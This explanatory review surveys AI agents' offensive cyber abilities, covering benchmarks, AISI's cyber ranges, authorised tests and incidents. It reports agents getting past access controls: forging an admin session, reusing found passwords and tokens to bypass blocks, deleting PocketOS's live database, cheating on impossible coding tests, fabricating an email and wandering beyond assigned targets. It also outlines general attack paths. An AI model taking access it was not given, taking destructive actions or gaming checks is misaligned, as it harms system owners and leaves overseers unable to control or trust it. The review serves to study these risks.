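In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of complete security tasks on real software, doubling the time limit from 30 to 60 minutes raised success rates substantially, but another 30 minutes added less. A larger budget still helped some models considerably. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 11.0% to 19.2% when its budget increased from $5 to $10 per task.

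All ten models in the study by McFadyen and colleagues were still improving on the cyber tasks at 50 million tokens. The threshold was low, however, since a model counted as still improving if the slope of its curve at that limit was at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving, but beyond a certain budget each would have gained more from starting independent attempts than from continuing. McFadyen and colleagues found that restarting helped less on tasks where the agent works in a persistent environment. Splitting the budget across ten attempts added 6.3 points on TerminalBench's command-line tasks and 2.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, and the newest models tended to gain least.

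The two results may be consistent, because McFadyen and colleagues stopped at 10 million tokens on TerminalBench and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, and restarting began to help only near those limits. An agent that restarts also loses its earlier progress. *CyberGym-E2E* tested a compromise in which the agent began with an empty context but kept the main lessons of its failed attempt. This broke the repetitive cycles that can occur in long runs.

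Spending more may help attackers more reliably than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares Cybench, a set of attack challenges, with BOTS v1, in which agents investigate security logs. Success on Cybench rose with spending. On BOTS v1, more expensive runs were not necessarily better, often because an agent that had missed the crucial field kept running searches. An attacker learns at once that a key has failed, while investigators may get no sign that they missed a log entry. The comparison covers only two benchmarks, though, and other defensive work, such as testing a repair, does give clear feedback.

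### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A test on a single machine doesn't show whether an agent can use its access to one machine to reach others. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing attack or defence. One of these, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from reconnaissance to full control. The agent starts with access to the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

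The steps fall into nine milestones. Two of them, credential theft and lateral movement, depend directly on access controls. Lateral movement means using access to one machine or account to reach another. It works only if the stolen credential is valid there and grants enough rights.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first to finish. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps overall, or about 18 in the seven attempts it didn't finish. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed, finishing two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

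In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to estimate these rates precisely. Six successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and three in ten with about 7% to 65%.

Over a chain of 32 steps, a modest improvement at each step could double the number of complete attacks. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, an agent would need a 96.3% success rate at each step, including any retries, to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. This calculation is a simplification, because real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can get stuck on one for most of a run.

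The number of tokens a model could use also affected its progress here. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. In April, Mythos Preview's average progress was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with more. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version's average progress levelled off below the full 32 steps within the same limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model they tested on the range, levelled off much lower, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability.

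Neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in April. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office-computing sections, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. In May, without a new model release, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts, so the April result no longer reflected the model's ability.

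*AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), which used a separate test range, found that leading systems could complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks, including gaining a foothold in a network and extending it, but were not yet reliable from start to finish.

### Missing defenders

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower ranges have no security team and little of the protective software that a company might run, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms. For this reason, AISI limited its conclusion in April to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker could already reach.

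Even a small risk of discovery at each step would greatly reduce an agent's chance of finishing all 32 steps. If each step carried a 2% chance that a defender would notice and shut the agent out for good, an agent that would otherwise finish 60% of the time would finish about 31% of the time. With a 10% risk per step, that would fall to about 2%. These figures assume one chance of detection per step, but an agent that makes dozens of noisy attempts at each step would give a defender many more.

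There is less evidence on stealth. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which said in March 2026 that attacks by then-current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In the tests in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from later that year, OpenAI's newer model was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at attacking networks but barely better at evading detection. It scored 100% on network attack simulations, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evading detection, against 51%.

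A captured flag also doesn't prove that the agent took the planned route. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read the record of a run to tell which weakness the agent exploited.

High test scores don't necessarily lead to harm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its release. This is a fair objection to using benchmarks to forecast harm. It is weaker as evidence about the models' abilities, because attackers also need access to the model, a target they can reach, and a reason to attack.

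### When nobody has planted a path

Every test described so far was certain to contain a weakness. A test on a live system, such as AISI's search of its own cloud platform, has no such guarantee. The completion rates therefore don't show how often agents would succeed against real companies, some of which may have no way through their access controls.

AISI has since built Zero Energy, a range without that guarantee. It simulates a small company that does sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research sections, single sign-on, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI did not plant a route through it. AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

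Two models solved the simulation by December. The agents started without login credentials and had to recover the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password in the research section. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate somewhat below 80%, but the difference from Sol is too large to attribute to chance, provided Sol had more than a few attempts.

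The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both cost roughly $10 or $11 an hour, less than the cheaper ARTEMIS configuration. The agents designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the protected services and combined what they learned from different systems. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

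An error in the router's settings let the agents make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether agents can break in from outside. In the next version, AISI plans to test agents starting outside the network separately from those starting inside.

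Other conditions helped the agents. The test's goal was to obtain a credential, and AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials from theft, because it did not work well in the simulation. Automated protection ran on individual machines, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions. The network had no cloud identity service, no real users, and none of the old equipment that accumulates in a working company. Such equipment could slow an agent by giving it more to examine, or help it by adding forgotten accounts.

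The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own.

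AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers get versions that refuse much of this work. That protection is weaker for models whose weights anyone can download. Probst and colleagues, for example, used a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which someone had already removed the refusals. In its comparisons of cyber ability, AISI found that recent downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects downloadable models comparable to Astra to appear during 2027.

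## Authorised tests on real systems

Zero Energy was still a simulation. In a working system, different people have changed the settings over many years for different reasons, and nobody knows beforehand whether those settings leave a way through the access controls. AISI tested agents under those conditions on a copy of the platform its researchers use.

### AISI's search of its own platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which agents looked for flaws in a staging copy of a platform that runs on rented cloud servers. The copy was a separate installation that held no real data, but the flaws the agents found in it applied equally to the live version.

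The imagined attacker already had command-line access to a developer's virtual machine and the permissions of an ordinary researcher. A dishonest employee or an outsider who had stolen a researcher's login would have the same access. From there, the agents tried to gain more permissions, read other researchers' data or take credentials.

AISI's staff used several leading models in three ways. They had a coding agent review the platform's private source code. They ran an autonomous agent on the platform itself and told it to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. A security researcher also worked alongside an agent, approving each action before it ran and following the best leads by hand.

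Both approaches that worked on the running platform uncovered a misconfiguration in how it kept users apart. An ordinary researcher could use it to gain privileges and reach other people's workloads and data, without those people clicking on anything. The attack path had five independent steps. AISI's engineers could follow it once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

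This is good evidence that agents can find paths that testers have not planted. It is much weaker evidence about how often they would succeed elsewhere, because it concerns one platform and AISI does not report how many runs failed. The path found for £150 also led from a researcher's account to other people's data, so an outsider would first have to get such an account.

Every model found at least one flaw worth fixing, but only the most capable models combined several flaws into a way to reach data they weren't authorised to see.

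### What the alarms caught

The staging copy had the same detection systems as the live platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one, which scans the cloud account and runs a small sensor on each machine, flagged unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to assume credentials.

Assuming a credential in a cloud account means requesting the temporary rights of another identity. A program in normal use tends to request the same few identities every day, while an agent looking for a way through access controls may try many and be refused repeatedly. Each refusal can leave a log entry that a defender could find.

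AISI doesn't say at which of the five steps the alerts came, or whether anyone could have acted on them in time to protect the data.

### Why reading the code produced more false alarms

The review of the source code produced the most reports that the models rated "high" or "critical". An engineer who knew the code well checked these reports and found that many described flaws that were less serious than the model claimed, or impossible to exploit. Some described deliberate trade-offs by AISI. In others, the model had overlooked a protection elsewhere in the code.

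Suppose the code at Marlow Maps lets the deployment program request any file from the backup store. An agent reading that code might report a critical flaw, but a separate rule on the store may refuse the request. The quickest way to find out is to try it. An agent testing the running system gets the refusal and moves on, whereas a code review can produce a claim that a person has to check. The code review took the least effort to start but used the most staff time, much of it from AISI's most experienced engineers.

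The same problem arose on a larger scale in the UK government's code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which staff from nine government organisations used leading models to search code that their departments had published. They found 407 weaknesses and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per weakness. The critical ones could have let an intruder bypass a login, read data or run programs on government machines. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

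One of the flaws was in an old automated workflow attached to an important digital service. Software that builds and releases code usually applies a security check to contributions from outsiders, but this workflow responded to comments, which the check did not cover. An outsider could have used a comment to run code on the build machine and potentially extract the credentials stored there.

Not all of the 407 findings were ways in, because departments already knew about some of them and had other protections in place. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that agents produced candidate findings far faster than people could validate them, so the teams added their own checks. One team passed each repository through six agents in turn, each challenging the previous agent's work. In one case this led to a lower rating, because an agent established that a backup mechanism existed. A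 team member still checked every line.

The centre concluded that many recent models scan code about equally well, and that how people organise the work matters more. AISI's exercise suggests that this isn't true of attacks on a running system, where the best models stood out by chaining several flaws together.

### Agents and professionals on a university network

Unlike the two UK exercises, Lin and colleagues' test of ARTEMIS compared agents with people. It used about 8,000 machines belonging to a university's computer science department. The ten professionals and the agents all started from the same kind of virtual machine, and each professional also had an ordinary student account. Two versions of ARTEMIS took part, one using GPT-5 throughout and the other combining several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

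The score for each valid finding depended on how serious the flaw was and how much skill it took to find and exploit. The table shows the results, including those of three runs with simpler agents.

| Searcher | Reports submitted | Valid reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
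| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The version with several models came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It also came second on the seriousness of the flaws alone, which matters more to an intruder than how much skill a flaw requires. It came third by number of valid findings. The GPT-5 version beat five professionals, one of them by only 0.2 points.

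Many of the valid findings were ordinary failures of access control. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into server management systems through default passwords and found shared folders that anyone on the network could open without logging in.

The agents differed from the professionals more clearly in their false alarms than in their scores. The professionals submitted 71 reports, of which one was wrong and one was a duplicate. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which six were wrong and one was a duplicate, even though ARTEMIS has a component that tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The stronger version's two errors were both claims of access it had not gained, which it rated "high" and "critical".

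Two other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task. ARTEMIS ran on the same underlying models and never refused, so whether a model refuses evidently depends on the instructions and software around it.

### What each side missed

Eight of the ten professionals found a web page that gave them control of a Windows machine without a password. ARTEMIS found the same page but had trouble with its graphical interface. It searched online for known flaws in the product, reported some minor problems with the settings and moved on. The strongest professionals were more likely to keep working on a discovery to see what further access they could gain.

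Lin and colleagues then chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail. It found each flaw at least once. As in the Linux tests by Probst and colleagues, the agent seems to have had more trouble noticing these weaknesses than exploiting them. But the agent had only one attempt at each level of hint, so the trials don't show how much help it needed.

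The human professionals also missed many flaws. Most of them found the same two, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. The ten professionals found 49 flaws in total, and none found more than 13, so a university that hired just one of them for ten hours would have learned of about a quarter of the flaws at most.

Lin and colleagues point out that their sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests. Each version of ARTEMIS had one scored run on one network, and another run might have changed its place in the ranking. The professionals had ten hours, while most penetration tests take one to two weeks.

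### Ten websites with a known answer

Wiz Research and Irregular compared agents with a human tester on ten prepared websites, each modelled on a real security failure. The weaknesses were planted, so the results belong with the laboratory evidence, but they help explain what goes wrong on real systems. The tester solved all ten, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved the same nine. Including failed runs, a success cost less than $1 on six of the sites and between $1 and $10 on the other three. The companies don't report the tester's hours or pay.

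On those three sites, the agents succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five will succeed is 83% at the lower rate and 99% at the higher one.

Every model failed on the site where somebody had left working credentials in the history of a public code repository. The tester thought to look there, but the agents kept attacking the website directly. Another site had a folder open to the internet. The agents wrote their own lists of likely folder names instead of using a standard search tool, and they failed whenever the list lacked the right name. An operator could correct both of the agents' mistakes with a line of instructions, so these weaknesses may not last long.

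The agents found fewer flaws when they had to choose their own targets, and each flaw cost 2 to 2.5 times as much to find. They were given the address under which all the sites sat but not told where to start. They jumped from site to site and seldom pursued a lead, whereas the tester concentrated on whatever looked promising.

Agents knew they had succeeded when they found the text hidden on each site. The companies found that without such a signal, agents report more false positives and exaggerate minor findings. The lack of a signal may explain much of the noise in AISI's code review. A search for "problems in this code" has no clear end, but an agent that must read another researcher's data can check whether it has done so.

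The companies also tried an agent on one real intrusion, the case in which it made 500 tool calls without finding the way in. The real intruder had logged in to a management page with a default password, read messages that contained cloud keys, and used the keys from a personal computer. The path through the forgotten dashboard at Marlow Maps was almost the same.

### Newer models

Later tests have used better models, though mostly on prepared targets. Sperisen and colleagues reused a set of challenges that people had attempted with the help of chatbots from August 2025. Almost everyone, including technically trained users, had failed to solve the harder ones in eight hours of work. Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models solved all the challenges, each in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. Nobody was defending the targets, and the person running Claude Code needed no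 security knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck.

People with agents also did well in a 72-hour contest between 120 teams using AI agents and 958 without them. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others. The advantage was smaller among skilled competitors, and the best human team solved more than the best AI team. Since people supervised the agents, the contest measured their combined performance.

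False alarms have persisted. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the security company Ethiack, ran agents with models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on three test applications containing 108 known flaws. Every agent missed many of the flaws in a single run. Combining three runs helped, but not equally for two agents that used the same Sonnet model. One nearly doubled the share of flaws it found and remained fairly accurate. The other produced so many false reports that its combined result scored below its average single run on a measure that favours accuracy. Repeated runs therefore add false reports as well as real findings, unless something filters out the false ones.

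The software around the model can do some of that filtering. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 attacked a deliberately vulnerable Windows network. The model produced 31 confirmed findings for $112 with structured software around it, compared with 18 for $149 with a direct prompt alone. The direct prompt did worse partly because the model spent tokens on flaws that did not exist.

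Agents also still lose track of credentials, sessions and routes between the stages of an attack, according to a review of 111 studies that Markovic (2026) describes in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*. A review of that size probably includes many older models, and recent results on AISI's platform and on Zero Energy show that some agents can now keep track of a long series of steps. There is less evidence about graphical interfaces. Lin and colleagues expect agents that can operate a screen to overcome much of that weakness, but none of these later tests measures it separately.

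Some practitioners think the comparison between AI tools and human testers is nearly settled in the tools' favour. A tester writing in Infosecurity Magazine's *The Beginning of the End of Human Penetration Testing* says that the newer tools he compared with people were much faster and at least as accurate. That is one person's experience, and it is hard to reconcile with the false reports that Conde and colleagues counted.

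### What the token bill leaves out

In the ARTEMIS study, the version of the agent that finished second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional at $60. The $18 an hour usually quoted for an agent doing a professional's work was the cost of the GPT-5 version, which finished seventh and made 11 reports, only six of them valid.

Both versions cost less per valid report than the professionals did. Ten hours cost about $182 for the GPT-5 version and $590 for the other, or roughly $30 and $66 per valid report. Each professional received a flat $2,000, or about $290 per valid report. But the agents' figures cover only tokens. A member of the research team watched the agents the whole time, ready to stop them, and someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. Counting only the watcher, and assuming pay of $60 an hour, the two versions would cost $78 and $119 an hour,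 more than a professional. One person might be able to watch several agents at once, which would lower the cost.

AISI's figures also exclude labour. At £400 a day, one engineer would have cost £4,000 over the two weeks, at least four times the project's token bill, and several teams took part.

Checking is the part of this work that grows with the number of reports. *AI pentesting in 2026* is a survey of 158 practitioners by Pentest-Tools.com, a company that sells testing software. Of the 147 who used AI to produce findings, about a quarter said that more than 25% of the results needed significant manual checking.

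*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how AI-generated reports overwhelmed the maintainers of cURL, a widely used networking program that paid outsiders for reports of security flaws. The share of valid reports fell from a long-term rate of 15% to 5% in 2025, so the maintainers had to read about 20 reports to find a real flaw, up from about seven. If each report takes half an hour to read, finding one real flaw takes ten hours instead of a little over three. The project stopped paying for reports in early 2026.

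A well-organised team with better models can get very different results. Mozilla, which used Claude Mythos Preview on its Firefox browser, reported 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with an average of about 21 a month in 2025.

A defender has to investigate each plausible report and repair the real flaws without breaking anything else. An intruder avoids most of this work and can try each path and drop the ones that fail, as long as the attempts go undetected.

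### What permission changes

The people who ran these tests risked little if they were noticed. The university's IT staff knew about the ARTEMIS test and approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have blocked. A real intruder who triggered the same alarms might have lost access within minutes, so the results show what the searchers could find when nobody stopped them.

Permission also came with restrictions that a criminal would not have faced. The rules forbade phishing, which means tricking people into giving up their credentials, and anything that might damage data or interrupt a service.

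Agents don't always stay within such limits. Lin and colleagues saw no agent leave the approved part of the network, but in the tests by Wiz Research and Irregular, one agent ran out of ideas for attacking its assigned website and began to explore the environment it was running in. It found a database that the companies had left reachable by mistake, took the hidden text and submitted it as its answer.

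## Agents on ordinary tasks that used access nobody gave them

Wiz Research and Irregular had told that agent to break into something. Other agents have got past access controls without being asked to, while looking up a document, proposing a code change or fixing a test system. In several of these cases, there was no attacker.

### A refusal treated as one more error

Coding agents run into many errors during ordinary work, such as a moved file or the wrong version of a program. A useful agent reads the error message and tries something else. A refusal of access also appears as a line of text, but trying something else may then be wrong, because someone may have withheld the access on purpose.

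An error message often doesn't show whether an agent was blocked on purpose or by a fault. Suppose a developer at Marlow Maps asks an agent to correct some prices in a test copy of the shop, but the key she gave it has expired. The database returns "access denied", as it would if the developers had decided to keep agents out. An employee could ask a colleague, but the agent searches the project's files for another key, finds the deployment key in an old settings file, and uses it to correct the prices. The database accepts the key because it is genuine, and the developer sees a finished task.

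This search is much shorter than an outsider's because the agent starts out logged in to a developer's machine, which holds files that programs use to connect to other systems. The agent needs to find only one working credential that it can read.

### Irregular's simulated company

Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, describes agents doing routine office jobs at MegaCorp, an invented company for which Irregular built a working network with servers and applications. The agents ran on publicly available models from Google, X, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Exploit every vulnerability’*.

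One job was research in the company's internal wiki. A lead agent took requests from staff and passed them to an analyst agent, which could run code, use the internet and log in to the wiki as an ordinary user. A staff member asked when the chief executive would step down and who would take over. The answer was in a single document that only administrators could open.

The analyst tried to open the document, was refused, and correctly reported that access was restricted. Irregular's instructions to the lead agent included "Do not take no for an answer!" and told it to make the analysts work creatively around obstacles. The lead agent rejected the report and sent the analyst back. In some runs it claimed that the board was furious, or ordered the analyst to use every exploit. No person had written that order, and neither agent's instructions mentioned security.

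The analyst then found a secret key in the wiki program's source code. The wiki used this key to sign the record that shows which user is logged in, so anyone with the key could produce a valid record for an administrator. The analyst produced one, opened the document and returned the answer.

The other case took place on a backup server, where an agent downloaded files for staff. This time the request came from an attacker, who had got into the company's chat system and asked for a malicious file. The attacker asked only for the download and didn't tell the agent how to get past any block. The agent's instructions described downloads as urgent and told it not to accept errors "for any reason". Protective software blocked the file, and the agent lacked the rights to override the block. It looked through the scripts in its own tools folder, found an administrator's password in one unrelated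 to downloads, and used it to complete the task.

Irregular says in its summary that such behaviour occurred in "a meaningful fraction of runs", but gives no count. On the backup server, the agent was very likely to stop when it was blocked, and Irregular describes a single run in which the download succeeded. The tests therefore show that agents with ordinary tools can do this, but not how often they would.

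Irregular also says MegaCorp did everything right by conventional standards, including least privilege. That seems generous, because an agent that can read an administrator's password has the administrator's rights in practice, even if its own account is restricted.

### What Anthropic saw in its own models

AI developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it and what they found. OpenAI's September 2024 card for its o1 model includes an early case. In a security test, o1 had to retrieve hidden text from a target machine. The machine failed to start, and o1 got the text through a management interface that the testers had left reachable by mistake.

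Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses the term "overly agentic" for a model that takes unapproved actions to solve a problem in ways the user did not intend. Papirus's *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor* describes two such cases from Anthropic's internal testing. In one, a user asked the model to propose a code change on GitHub, a website that hosts code repositories. The model was not logged in. Instead of asking for credentials, it searched the system, found another person's access token and used it. In the other, the model had no tool for reaching an internal knowledge base it needed, so it used a token it found on the machine to send a message through Slack, the company's chat system. Irregular, citing Anthropic, adds that the model knew one of the tokens belonged to a different user.

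Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company caught occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, attempts to access a service illegitimately. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, about the same rate as for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic found that the attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any goal of the model's own.

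Even a rate of one in 10,000 completions can matter, because an agent can take hundreds of steps in one job. If each completion is a single model response, and attempts occur at exactly that rate and are evenly spread, a job of 200 responses has about a 2% chance of containing an attempt. Attempts are probably not evenly spread. *Section 4a*, a reader's notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the same upper limit for that model and adds that attempts were most common when it lacked credentials or faced an outage. An agent that has just been refused access is therefore more likely to try something improper than the average suggests. The published rate covers only attempts that monitoring detected, and it doesn't separate the use of found credentials from other kinds of attempt.

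Anthropic tested the behaviour more directly by altering some computer tasks so that the intended solution was impossible but an obviously improper one was available, such as taking credentials to get past a login. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to use these improper solutions, but it used other workarounds more often than earlier models did. When the email it had to forward did not exist, it sometimes wrote one and sent it. It also frequently used accidentally exposed programming interfaces, although it had been instructed to work only through the screen.

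So a model can get better at avoiding obvious misuse of a credential while becoming more inclined to improvise elsewhere. The problem continued in later models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card, which also covers Mythos 5, reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car rental firms. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and looked for an access token that would let it do this.

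The agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete any of the company's data at Railway, its hosting provider. The agent deleted the live database and the backups stored with it in a single request that took nine seconds. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

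In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database. He also reports that Railway later recovered all the data.

The two disagree about the permissions. Crane complains that every Railway token effectively has full rights, because customers can't limit one to a particular operation or environment. Abdelwahab replies that customers could create narrower tokens, for a single workspace or project, but he concedes that the creation process did not make this choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the broadest access. Both may be partly right. Abdelwahab says a project token limits where the holder can act, even down to one environment, but he mentions no ordinary token that can only manage domains. A narrower token might therefore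 still have allowed the deletion.

Railway's software accepted the request because the token was valid. Automated scripts send requests of the same form. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

The agent's "confession" got much of the attention, but it is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. When Crane asked for the reason, the agent listed the rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises skepticism because a chatbot's reports about itself can be misleading. A model can write a convincing explanation from the record of the conversation even if that explanation isn't what led to the deletion request. One rule the agent quoted prohibited destructive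 commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The rule did not mention storage volumes or stray tokens, although its purpose was clear enough.

Other accounts are harder to verify. Irregular cites a case from February 2026, based on a Reddit post, in which a login requirement stopped a coding agent from shutting down a web server and the agent found another way to get administrator rights. The PocketOS case is much better supported, because Railway confirms Crane's account of how the agent got the token, even though Crane blames Railway for much of the damage.

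### Prompts and permissions, or training

One explanation is that the people who deploy agents are responsible, because they write prompts that urge persistence and leave powerful credentials where agents can use them. Irregular's list of contributing factors mostly fits this explanation. It includes motivational prompts, pairs of agents that push each other on, and unrestricted tools such as a command line. If these are the main causes, the behaviour should largely disappear when the prompt is neutral or tells the agent to stop when it is refused access.

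The other explanation is that training can reward this behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. If the score depends only on whether the task gets done, an agent that stops to report a missing permission scores zero, the same as one that fails through incompetence, while an agent that uses an access key it happened to find gets full marks. If this explanation is right, the behaviour should appear without any urging, persist to some extent despite instructions against it, and vary between models given the same prompt.

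Irregular's experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because it didn't test agents without the urging. Agents given the same instructions sometimes stopped and sometimes didn't, which is consistent with both.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes a test in which Anthropic gave its models programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. A model could either give up or cheat, for example by writing code that only satisfied the tests supplied with the task. Anthropic compared minimal instructions with a prompt that asked the model not to cheat and to say if a task was unreasonable.

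| Model | Cheated with minimal instructions | Cheated when asked to report the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% |

Three of the four models cheated about half the time, although nobody had urged them to persist. The added instruction cut the rate by more than half for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but every model still cheated on at least a fifth of the tasks. The instruction may have helped partly by giving the models an acceptable way to finish without a solution, which the lead agent at MegaCorp never gave its analyst. Opus 4.6 cheated 0% of the time on a set of difficult programming tasks that did have solutions, which suggests that models are more likely to cheat when the legitimate route is blocked. These percentages measure cheating on tests, so they cannot be used to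 estimate how often agents would use other people's credentials.

The altered computer tasks give the training explanation some support. Opus 4.6 used workarounds even when its instructions discouraged them, and earlier models had not. The tasks were the same, so the difference has to come from the model, though it could come from some part of training other than a reward for finishing. Anthropic also reviewed several hundred thousand records of the model's behaviour during training and found over-eager actions among the most common concerns, but this doesn't show that the scoring rewarded them.

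Irregular also suggests that models may treat a refusal as a reason to investigate because they have read a great deal of writing by security researchers, who do the same. The access-denied page on MegaCorp's wiki invited readers to report security flaws and pointed to a list of earlier ones. Irregular thinks such cues encouraged the analyst to look for a flaw, but does not report running the same job without that text, which would be an easy way to check.

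Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar misbehaviour is appearing at several developers even though they have billions of dollars' worth of reasons to prevent it. The article also covers the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but Hobbhahn was speaking of misbehaviour in general. He considers the science too immature to show whether it is inevitable. His observation is evidence against the explanation that a quirk of one company's training causes the misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that prompts cause it, since customers probably write much the same instructions for every developer's models.

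On this evidence, both explanations are partly right. Training leaves models with some tendency to work around obstacles, and a prompt can strengthen or weaken that tendency considerably. A better test would block a model's task, leave a usable key where the model can find it, vary only the prompt, and repeat this with successive versions of the same model. Anthropic's altered computer tasks come close to this, but the company doesn't separately report how often models used credentials.

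Permissions limit what an agent can do once it tries. If the PocketOS token had worked only for web domains, the request to delete the volume would have failed. The agent would then have faced another refusal, and the result would have depended on which other tokens it could find.

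## Forensic accounts of real intrusions

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing picked up stray credentials, as the PocketOS agent had, and used them in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented intrusion by AI agents, because Hugging Face had its server logs, OpenAI had its agents' transcripts, and outside researchers read many of those transcripts.

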